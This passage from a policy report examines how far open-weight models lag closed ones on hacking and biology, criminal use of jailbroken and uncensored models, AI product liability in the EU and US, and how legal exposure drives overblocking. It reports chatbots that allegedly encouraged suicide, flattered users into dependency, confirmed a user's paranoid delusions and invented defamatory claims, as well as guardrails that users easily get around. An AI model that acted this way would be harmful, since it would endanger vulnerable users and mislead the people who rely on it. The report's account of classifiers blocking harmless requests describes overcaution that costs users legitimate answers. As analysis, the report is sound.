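Other estimates concern hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and none of the networks had active defenders.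 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) examined GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Date | Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General ability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
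| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | About 3 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, but Lee and Barry's later figure, based on a different index, is at the upper end of AISI's new range. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill.

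There is less evidence on biology. In August 2025, OpenAI tested models on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). That result is more than a year old, and a good score doesn't prove that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

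### What a few months can buy

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the strongest closed models time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same capabilities without the safeguards. If nobody fixes anything in that time, the lag only postpones the harm. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. After four months, 25% are left, and after seven months, about 9%. Extending the lag from four months to seven would then remove almost two-thirds of the flaws that attackers could still have used.

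The time defenders gain from a restriction can differ from the lag between release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that anyone who claims a restriction gives defenders time should first name the people it delays, list the substitutes available to them, and state what protection defenders can put in place and by when. A restriction may not delay a government with its own AI laboratories, but it may delay a small-time fraudster for longer than the lag.

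Fixing flaws also carries a risk, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the updates shipped. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore benefit from the delay only if their fixes reach users' machines, which can take much longer than writing them.

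Software updates can't protect people from a biological virus. A delay in biology helps if governments and companies use the time for other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Bengio and colleagues list among their research priorities.

### What criminals use

If criminals already relied on uncensored models, filters on hosted services would not affect them much. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for evidence in an archive of cybercrime forum posts, using 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They sorted the threads by topic with software and read about 3,200 closely.

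Hughes and colleagues found many advertisements for "Dark AI", meaning chatbots sold as jailbroken or retrained for crime, and many requests for free access, but very little discussion of whether these tools were useful. WormGPT, a popular one, never had as many as 25 threads about it at any time. Forum members mostly used mainstream products, often for routine programming, and AI had made the most difference in areas that were already automated, such as social media bots and manipulating search results. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. They concluded that guardrails were having a real effect in preventing new harms from growing.

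This supports the case for filters in one respect, because criminals who prefer mainstream products encounter them. It also suggests there was less harm to prevent than many people feared. But the evidence comes from forum posts, and successful criminals may keep quiet. The study doesn't cover organised crime groups or government hackers, who are more likely to have the skill to use a very capable model. Its main sample also ends four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

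Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used model descriptions and family trees on the sharing site Hugging Face to identify 11,598 uncensored models, then looked for products that used them. They found 52 web applications, 229 open-source applications on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. The products offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, malicious code and help with hacking. On the forums, experienced users also taught newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots.

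These findings show that people build and sell such services, but not how many crimes they enable. Lin and colleagues tested only 84 of the models, though all 84 were uncensored. They also counted base models that had never had safety training. Their most striking figure, over 19 million downloads, is for one of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, and many of those downloads must have been for ordinary research and business.

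People who want to avoid the filters on hosted services have many uncensored models to choose from. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks 3,471 original collections of them and 8,164 redistributions. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common means of producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Filters on hosted image generators have not stopped this crime, although it might be more common without them.

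The case of Grok, the chatbot built into X, suggests that filtering may prevent harm even when open models exist. Hughes and colleagues recall that in early 2026 people used its lightly restricted image generator to make sexualised and violent pictures of real people without their consent, which led to calls to ban the platform. Open-weight image generators that could do the same already existed, so a hosted service with few restrictions should have made little difference if filters only moved misuse elsewhere. Many people will probably misuse an easily available tool but won't install and modify a model to do the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that websites significantly hinder many casual misusers when they take down harmful open-weight models.

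### Displacement or denial?

The best argument that filters only displace misuse is that open-weight models catch up quickly and then cost less. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, though DeepSeek didn't get as far. Safeguards on the open-weight models barely hindered AISI's tests. A serious criminal can wait a few months and then work without any filter, while people such as Herman Õunapuu, who only wanted to secure his own product, are already being blocked.

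Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged this autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with more security incidents but no sudden leap in risk.

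Supporters of filters can answer that a filter only has to keep the most dangerous help from attackers until defenders catch up, and that defenders are slow. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in the same article that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more, but Papadatos calls this overstated. If Delangue is right, defenders gain a lot from open access to strong models, but they still need time to build and install the defence.

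The calm that Lambert described fits both arguments. Mythos-level hacking may never have been as dangerous as Anthropic feared, or defenders may have used their head start well. By the end of October, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures had made him nervous, though he largely stood by his view (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). The disclosures don't settle the question either, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a flaw they report and fix may never hurt anyone.

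Lambert says his opponents have in effect made a falsifiable prediction that today's open-weight models will cause unprecedented harm by crippling digital infrastructure. Checking that prediction would test how dangerous the models are. To test the filters, investigators would also need to know which systems their owners had fixed during the delay, and whether attackers were already using equally advanced exploits before GLM-5.3 came out.

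If such attacks were rare before its release and then rose sharply, mainly against unfixed systems, the filters had been keeping a useful capability from attackers, and the delay had protected those who used it to fix their systems. If attacks did not rise even against unfixed systems, the filters had been preventing little harm. If attacks were already common when only filtered models were capable enough to help, attackers were getting past the filters or did not need the models. The hardest part would be establishing which model an attacker used, because a self-hosted model leaves no records with a provider.

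## What the law makes providers answerable for

When a hosted model contributes to an injury, the victim can usually identify the company that runs it. Whether that company has to pay depends on the kind of claim, because each kind requires different proof.

| Kind of claim | Who brings it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person | The company had a duty of care towards them, took too little care, and so caused the injury |
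| Strict product liability | The injured person | The product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the company was |
| Breach of a statute that allows private lawsuits | A person the breach has injured | The company broke a specific rule, and they suffered for it |
| Regulatory penalty | A regulator or attorney general | The company broke a rule, often whether or not anyone was hurt |

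Negligence and product liability are old bodies of law that judges are now applying to AI. Most of the specific duties are recent, and legislators often wrote them for one kind of product, such as companion chatbots.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), counts software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

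*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill to implement the directive. Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, because it binds governments. So an Austrian claimant may for now have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

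The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline. A chatbot already on sale stays under the 1985 directive until its maker substantially modifies it, which can happen through a software update. Unless product safety rules set another test, an update counts as a substantial modification only if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Putting a much more capable model behind an existing app could meet both conditions.

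A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Judges have to consider its foreseeable uses, including misuse by children, and a company can't avoid liability just by listing every risk in a warning. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, judges must also consider any failure to do so. A court could apply that rule to a guardrail model that one company sells to another. If a provider tightens its classifier after an accident, the improvement alone does not prove that the old version was defective.

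Whether a product is defective depends on its safety, not its fitness for use. A user whom a classifier wrongly blocks therefore has no claim under the directive, however much work they lose.

The directive also covers only some kinds of damage. A claimant can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents, using the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money.

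Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because the company holds most of the records, the directive makes this easier:

- Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it has. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
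- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the model works inside.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time.

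These rules would have helped the two mothers who sued Character.AI. A European judge could have ordered the company to disclose the messages it withheld from Megan Garcia, while restricting who could read them. The $100 liability cap in Jane Doe's contract would have had no effect, because a contract can't limit a claim under the directive.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect lies in software it still controls or in its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The provider of a hosted model keeps that control, so this defence is harder for it to use. The developer of an open model can't alter weights that people have already downloaded, so it has a better argument that it isn't liable for a defect somebody else introduced by training the model not to refuse requests.

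Chatbot companies will probably rely most on a sentence in the directive's preamble that says information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed harmful advice about treating pain with horseradish. A company could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is likewise only bad information. The claimant could reply that the chatbot is software that composed the answer, and that the directive holds manufacturers responsible when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. This reply looks stronger if the complaint is about the system's behaviour over weeks of conversation than if it is about a single wrong fact.

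The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who have to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how to divide responsibility among companies in a supply chain. Later in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the parliament was split over reviving such rules. A Green member who wanted them compared AI to a phone charger, which nobody would call innovative if it exploded in someone's house.

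### The open-source exemption

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, because liability could discourage research and innovation. Uploading software to a public repository does not count as putting a product on the market unless it is part of a business. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model in her spare time and uploads it for anyone to use, change and pass on is probably exempt.

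The exemption is less certain for large companies. The directive covers products that companies supply in the course of business, even for free. It also covers software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. OpenAI does not charge for the gpt-oss weights, but a court might still consider their release part of its business.

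A second uncertainty is what "open source" means for AI. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, but it does not mention model weights. A model may fall outside that description if its developer publishes the weights without the training code, or forbids certain uses in the licence.

The exemption also does not cover companies that make money from the software. If a business builds the hobbyist's model into a paid app and a defect in the model injures a customer, the business is liable as the manufacturer and the hobbyist is not. A company that sells access to a free uncensored model therefore takes on that liability.

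### Lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so victims have relied mainly on state law. The most important ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son Sewell. She sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. According to the order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the defendants mainly argued that the Constitution's protection of free speech barred the claims and that the app was not a product.

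Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her central holding, that the app is a product as far as the claims arise from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Garcia complained partly about what the characters said, including remarks about suicide. The judge reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. Her distinction is close to the European one between software and information, and is just as hard to apply to a product whose whole function is to write text.

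Google tried to leave the case because it had not made or distributed the app. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge accepted that Google could still be liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design, and had given the company access to technical infrastructure that the app needed. Tech Policy Press attributes the ruling to the cloud infrastructure alone, which would worry every company that rents out computers. Winston & Strawn's fuller account suggests a narrower risk, because an ordinary cloud host does not help design its customers' models.

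The ruling did not establish that the app had caused Sewell's death, because at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the deal also covered four other cases. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Because of the settlement, no jury reached a verdict, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

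Matthew Raine and his wife sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if its design caused the injury and the manufacturer can't prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Raines' allegation is relevant to the second test because a filter that the company already runs for another purpose is good evidence that a safer design was feasible.

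In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others so that one court could manage the evidence and legal arguments they share. The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all 12 until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Raine opposed it. The petition for the grouping alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable guardrails or warnings and designed it to encourage dependency, through features such as flattery and lasting memory of intimate details. Bernard and Hendrix reported that Tech Justice Law expected, in October, that four new suits would join the group.

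Some of these cases concern people who never used the product. First County Bank is suing on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that a separate federal suit on behalf of the son's estate was also going ahead.

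When third parties sue, the dispute is often about whether the provider owed them a duty and could have foreseen the harm. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense would be harder to make if a classifier had flagged the conversations, because the flag would be a record that the company had noticed something.

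A court can also order a provider to restrict a user's access before trial. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May.

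The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October mainly allege that it falsely told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe. They cite guardrails that users can easily get around. This charge doesn't depend on proving that a defect injured a particular person. A company that advertises strong filters can therefore face a claim because the filters were weaker than it said, in addition to any claims from people the filters failed to protect. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

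### Are the model's words the company's own?

American websites have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Act in lawsuits over what their users post. The section bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that comes from "another information content provider". But anyone responsible even in part for creating the information counts as a provider. A chatbot composes its answers, so its operator will struggle to argue that they came from someone else. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, though the court did not rule on the point. An operator has a better argument when its system only quotes or lists what other people wrote.

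The protection has also become less useful to the companies that have it. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held, in cases against social media companies, that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that the law's main benefit was ending weak cases early. A company that wins later in a lawsuit has to pay more in legal fees.

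According to Glyn Moody in Techdirt, a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as Google's own content. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and the court temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. None of the pages linked in the summaries had made the connection, so Google could not attribute the claims to another author.

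If a model's words count as the company's own, an American company can argue that they are protected speech. The defence in Garcia compared the suit with earlier ones over music, films and video games that courts had dismissed (George Mason University slides, 2026). Judge Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that the defendants had no automatic right to appeal at once. The case then settled, leaving the question open.

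In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must also prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. It is unclear how anyone would prove that about a company whose model invented the statement. The activist Robby Starbuck is trying to do so in a suit against Google. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes his theory as relying on what Google's chatbot allegedly disclosed about the company.

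### Duties written for chatbots and images

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship. The operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled. For users it knows to be children, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. A person injured by a violation can sue without having to show that software is a product, and can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

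New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. It requires providers to have a similar procedure for suicidal users and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Both laws place the duty on whoever offers the companion to the public, so a developer that only supplies the underlying model is less exposed to liability.

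The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of real people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. This applies whether the person publishing an image made it with a hosted service or on a home computer. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request or face enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. The act does not require developers to stop their models from generating these images.

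The proposed AI LEAD Act would go much further by creating a federal product liability claim against AI developers, so victims would not have to win Garcia's argument again in each state.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state can fine a company that fails to do so, but a victim can't use either law to claim compensation. A company's failure to follow its published safety plan might still help a victim in a negligence case.

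In the United Kingdom, the regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The act covers services where users can share content with each other, including AI-generated content, and services that search several websites. Services that publish pornography must check users' ages. X falls under the act because people post Grok's images there, and Ofcom opened an investigation into it in January 2026. The act as Parliament wrote it did not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user and does not search the web, but the government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

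### One harmful answer under two legal systems

Suppose a woman with toothache asks a health app how many painkillers she can safely take. The app gives a number that is far too high, and she spends two weeks in hospital with liver damage. She loses €20,000 in wages and medical costs. A small company built the app on an American developer's model, which it rents through a cloud company.

If she lives in an EU country that has adopted the directive, and the app came out after the deadline, she would bring her claim against the app maker first. She has a good argument that the app lacked the safety its users could expect, because it is foreseeable that they will ask about doses. The app maker will answer that the dose was only information. If the app maker has a zero-data-retention agreement with the developer, the developer may have no copy of the conversation to disclose, and she will need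 the one on her phone.

She can also claim against the developer if a defect in the model made the app defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that the app's design or the app maker's instructions caused the problem, such as an instruction always to give a firm number. If both companies are liable, she can collect the full €20,000 from either, and they can dispute later how to split it.

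In California she would have to convince a judge that the app is a product and that her complaint is about its design, such as the lack of any check on doses, rather than about one wrong sentence. She could also claim negligence if the app maker had released it without testing it on questions like hers. SB 243 would probably not help her, because it covers companion chatbots and a health app is not usually one.

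| Who | EU directive | California |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | Liable as manufacturer if the app was defective | Main target for both negligence and product liability |
| Model developer | Liable if its model was a defective component | Possibly liable for a component, if the court follows Garcia |
| Cloud host | Not for renting out computers; possibly if it imports the model or sells it under its own name | Unlikely, unless it helped to build the app |
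| Publisher of open weights | Exempt if the release is open source and non-commercial | No special exemption, but harder to link to the injury |
| Person running the model at home | Not liable without a commercial activity | Liable for their own careless or criminal acts |

If she had asked an open-weight model on her own laptop, she would have had no app maker or host to sue. In Europe, the exemption might protect the publisher of the weights. A commercial publisher that did not qualify for it could still argue that she had contributed to her injury by switching off its filter, and a court could reduce her compensation.

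The law is less settled when software acts on its own. In August 2026 the same appeals court that narrowed Section 230 held that, under the federal hacking law, it is a person, not an AI agent, who gains access to a computer. Masnick, writing in Techdirt, points out that it is hard to decide which person. When an agent breaks into a stranger's system, its user may have given it a harmless goal, and its developer may never have heard of the target.

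## Whether legal exposure makes restrictions spread

The maker of the health app in the previous section could avoid another lawsuit by refusing every question about doses. People with toothache would lose a useful answer, but they could hardly sue over it. If many companies do this, they will respond to a law about dangerous answers by withholding harmless ones too, and restrictions may spread to subjects the law doesn't cover. Internet companies' responses to copyright, sex-trafficking and hate-speech laws provide two decades of evidence on whether this happens. The evidence on AI companies is weaker, partly because lawsuits, new laws, bad press and stronger models all arrived at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

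### Who pays for a wrong block

Legal scholars call the mechanism collateral censorship. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) defines it as a state pressuring one party, such as a social media company, to control what another party says. Balkin expects the company to err on the side of caution, because turning away a few speakers hardly affects its business, while repeated liability for what other people say might ruin it.

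Liability for speech discourages some speech even when it falls on the speaker. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) explains why the problem is worse when it falls on an intermediary, such as a company that hosts blogs. Someone who blogs about fraud at work has seen the evidence and may gain a reputation, revenge, or the satisfaction of warning others. The host has neither the evidence nor these rewards. It earns about the same from advertising with or without the post, and it has many other posts to check and little time to do so. It will therefore delete posts that their authors would have risked publishing, and accurate whistleblowing may be among the first speech removed.

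The threshold formula, p > C / (C + L), shows how legal exposure affects a safety classifier. If the provider loses 1 unit from a wrong block (C) and 99 from a missed harm (L), the threshold is 1%, as before. If a new law raises L to 999, the threshold falls to 1 / 1,000, or 0.1%, even though the requests and the classifier are the same.

Suppose 3,000 requests fall between the two thresholds and 0.3% of them are harmful. The provider now blocks 9 more harmful requests and 2,991 more harmless ones. It saves 9 × 999, or 8,991 units, and loses 2,991, so it gains overall. Whether the public gains depends on the actual harm from each missed request. If that harm is 999 units, the provider was too lax before and the law has corrected it. If it is 99 units, the extra blocks prevent 891 units of harm but cause a loss of at least 2,991, and more if users lose more than the provider does. A rise in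 blocking after a new law therefore does not by itself show that the law went too far.

Competition can raise the threshold again. If wrong blocks drive customers to a rival and C rises to 10, the threshold returns to 10 / 1,009, or about 1%, even with L at 999. Wu doubts that this works well for websites, because users often have little real choice and don't know what a site has removed. A safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they follow set steps, can also raise the threshold by lowering L. But if a company has to delete content to keep that protection, the safe harbour gives it a good reason to delete.

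Wu's theory does not strictly apply to a company that is itself the speaker, and courts may well treat a chatbot's answers as the company's own words. Balkin makes a similar exception for newspapers, which the law assumes will defend what their reporters write. A chatbot company has much less reason to defend any one answer, because it usually collects the same subscription whether it answers or not, and most of the loss falls on the user. The incentive to overblock therefore remains even if "collateral censorship" is the wrong legal name. The Free Speech Center adds that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper, can't review every sentence before publishing it. The developer's practical alternative is to restrict whole kinds of answer.

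*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) applies this to false statements about people. A developer that can't predict what its model will say about someone might build one that says only nice things about people, or nothing at all. Such a model would be a poor history tutor. A law that requires proof that the developer knew or was reckless would strengthen Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will avoid looking for problems.

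In late 2024 users found a small case similar to the silent version, in which ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had been to prison. The block also affected questions about anyone else called Brian Hood. OpenAI did not say that his threat was the reason, but it very likely was.

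### Copyright notices

The best-studied example is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which gives online services a safe harbour. A service that promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains does not have to pay for the infringement. Whoever posted the material can contest the removal. The penalties are lopsided. A service that loses a case over a work it left up can owe up to $150,000, while someone who sends an abusive notice owes only the damages the other side can prove.

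*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on a survey and interviews of nearly three dozen services and senders of takedown notices. Law students also checked a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity, and in one of every 25 the targeted material did not match the copyrighted work. Most services said they removed material when they were unsure, and four removed everything they were asked to. One provider described rejecting a notice as "betting the company", even though it had a board to review borderline cases.

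According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Google acted on 97.5% of the takedown requests it received. Even if every request it refused was questionable, it would have honoured about nine in ten of the questionable ones.

The 30% is not a reliable error rate, because a request counts as questionable if, for example, the use might be legal under the fair-use exception, and a court could still have sided with the copyright owner. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that most of the notices had gone to Google, so the sample says little about other companies. Google helped fund the study, though Urban and colleagues state that no funder influenced it.

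Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren found far fewer mistakes when they analyzed requests to remove 9,890 web addresses on Israeli sites from Google search (summarized in Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2021). Of the requests that were really about copyright, at least 88% concerned clear infringement and only 5% were probably mistaken. But 66% of all the requests had nothing to do with copyright. Most of those came from one person and concerned damage to someone's reputation, so the copyright procedure had also become a way to suppress criticism.

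Experiments that use plainly legal material avoid disputes about whether a removal was justified. The Stanford list describes one in which the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century political essay with ten internet providers and then sent them false copyright complaints. Seven providers took it down. Researchers at Oxford did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked for the formal statements that the DMCA requires, including one under penalty of perjury. The design is good because the text stayed the same while the legal setting changed, but one provider from each country is too few to represent it.

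Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec also used an experiment to test a remedy. Creators could pay a deposit to take a removal to an independent arbitrator, and if the creator won, the platform had to refund the deposit. This fee raised C in the formula. The platforms in the experiment then removed content less indiscriminately, and more cases ended with the right decision.

Urban and colleagues also found that some large services went beyond what the DMCA requires by filtering uploads automatically, keeping removed files from reappearing, or signing private agreements with copyright owners. Services that received huge numbers of automated notices tended to adopt such measures, though the sample was too small to establish a trend. Smaller services feared that these measures would become the norm and that they could not afford them. As defenders of competition would predict, services with loyal communities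 were more willing to reject doubtful notices, partly because they expected angry users to leave otherwise.

### Closures after FOSTA

In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA, which made it a crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Aggravated violations carry up to 25 years in prison, and victims can sue. The classified-ads site Craigslist closed its American personals section in March, the week of the Senate vote. KQED quotes its explanation: "We can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services". Craigslist's farewell message addressed the millions of couples who had met through the section, so the closure affected people the law was not aimed at. The Urban Justice Center records that Reddit shut at least four forums about sex work at the same time without saying why.

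*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that many platforms in the wider market closed or suspended their American operations, and others moved abroad, mainly to Europe. GAO could not tell how much of this was due to FOSTA, because federal agents had seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex, five days before the law took effect. But the seizure can't explain why Craigslist closed its personals section, because Craigslist did so about two weeks before the seizure.

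By March 2021 the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new criminal provision, and a court had dismissed the only civil claim. The platforms had therefore reacted to the possibility of legal action, which supports the idea that exposure alone can lead companies to restrict. A GAO official told Filter that three years might be too soon to call the law useless, and prosecutors told GAO that older laws had served them well.

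FOSTA harmed some of the people it was supposed to protect. According to Brookings, studies suggest that the law put sex workers at greater risk, because some lost the websites they relied on and had to work on the street. GAO found that investigators had more trouble collecting tips and evidence after platforms moved overseas.

GAO also describes a restriction that needed no new law. In 2010, Craigslist removed its "adult" section after 17 state attorneys general pressed it over prostitution and trafficking. Buyers and sellers moved to Backpage.

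### Germany's fines for hate speech

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, seemed likely to have the same effect. It required social media companies to take down many kinds of illegal speech within 24 hours of a complaint, and companies that systematically failed to do so faced fines of up to €50 million. Critics expected companies to delete posts without first checking carefully whether they were illegal.

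The companies' first reports did not fit that prediction. In the first half of 2018, Facebook acted on 21.2% of the items reported to it under the law and Twitter on 10.8%, according to a study published by the Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremism online. For YouTube, the share was about 24% (58,297 of 241,827 items), based on figures from the Berlin institute HIIG. The Counter Extremism Project concluded that the law had not produced mass takedowns, but suspected the companies of evading strict compliance.

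A low removal rate doesn't show that the removals were correct. If only 5% of reported posts were illegal, a company that removed 20% would still be removing too many. A company might also delete doubtful posts under its own rules before anyone complains under the law. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, considers the companies' reports unsuitable as a basis for developing the law or copying it elsewhere. According to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*, the German government's 2020 evaluation also had too little data to judge the quality of the companies' decisions.

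The Mannheim project compared German and Austrian tweets before and after the law took effect. Austrians speak the same language and see many of the same news stories, but the law did not cover them, so it probably caused any change that appears only among Germans. *Combating online hate speech* reports that hate speech in tweets about migration fell in intensity and volume, while tweets on other subjects and the general style of users' tweets did not change. This is the most direct evidence from any of the three laws against the spread of restrictions, but it measures what people posted, not how many lawful posts Twitter removed.

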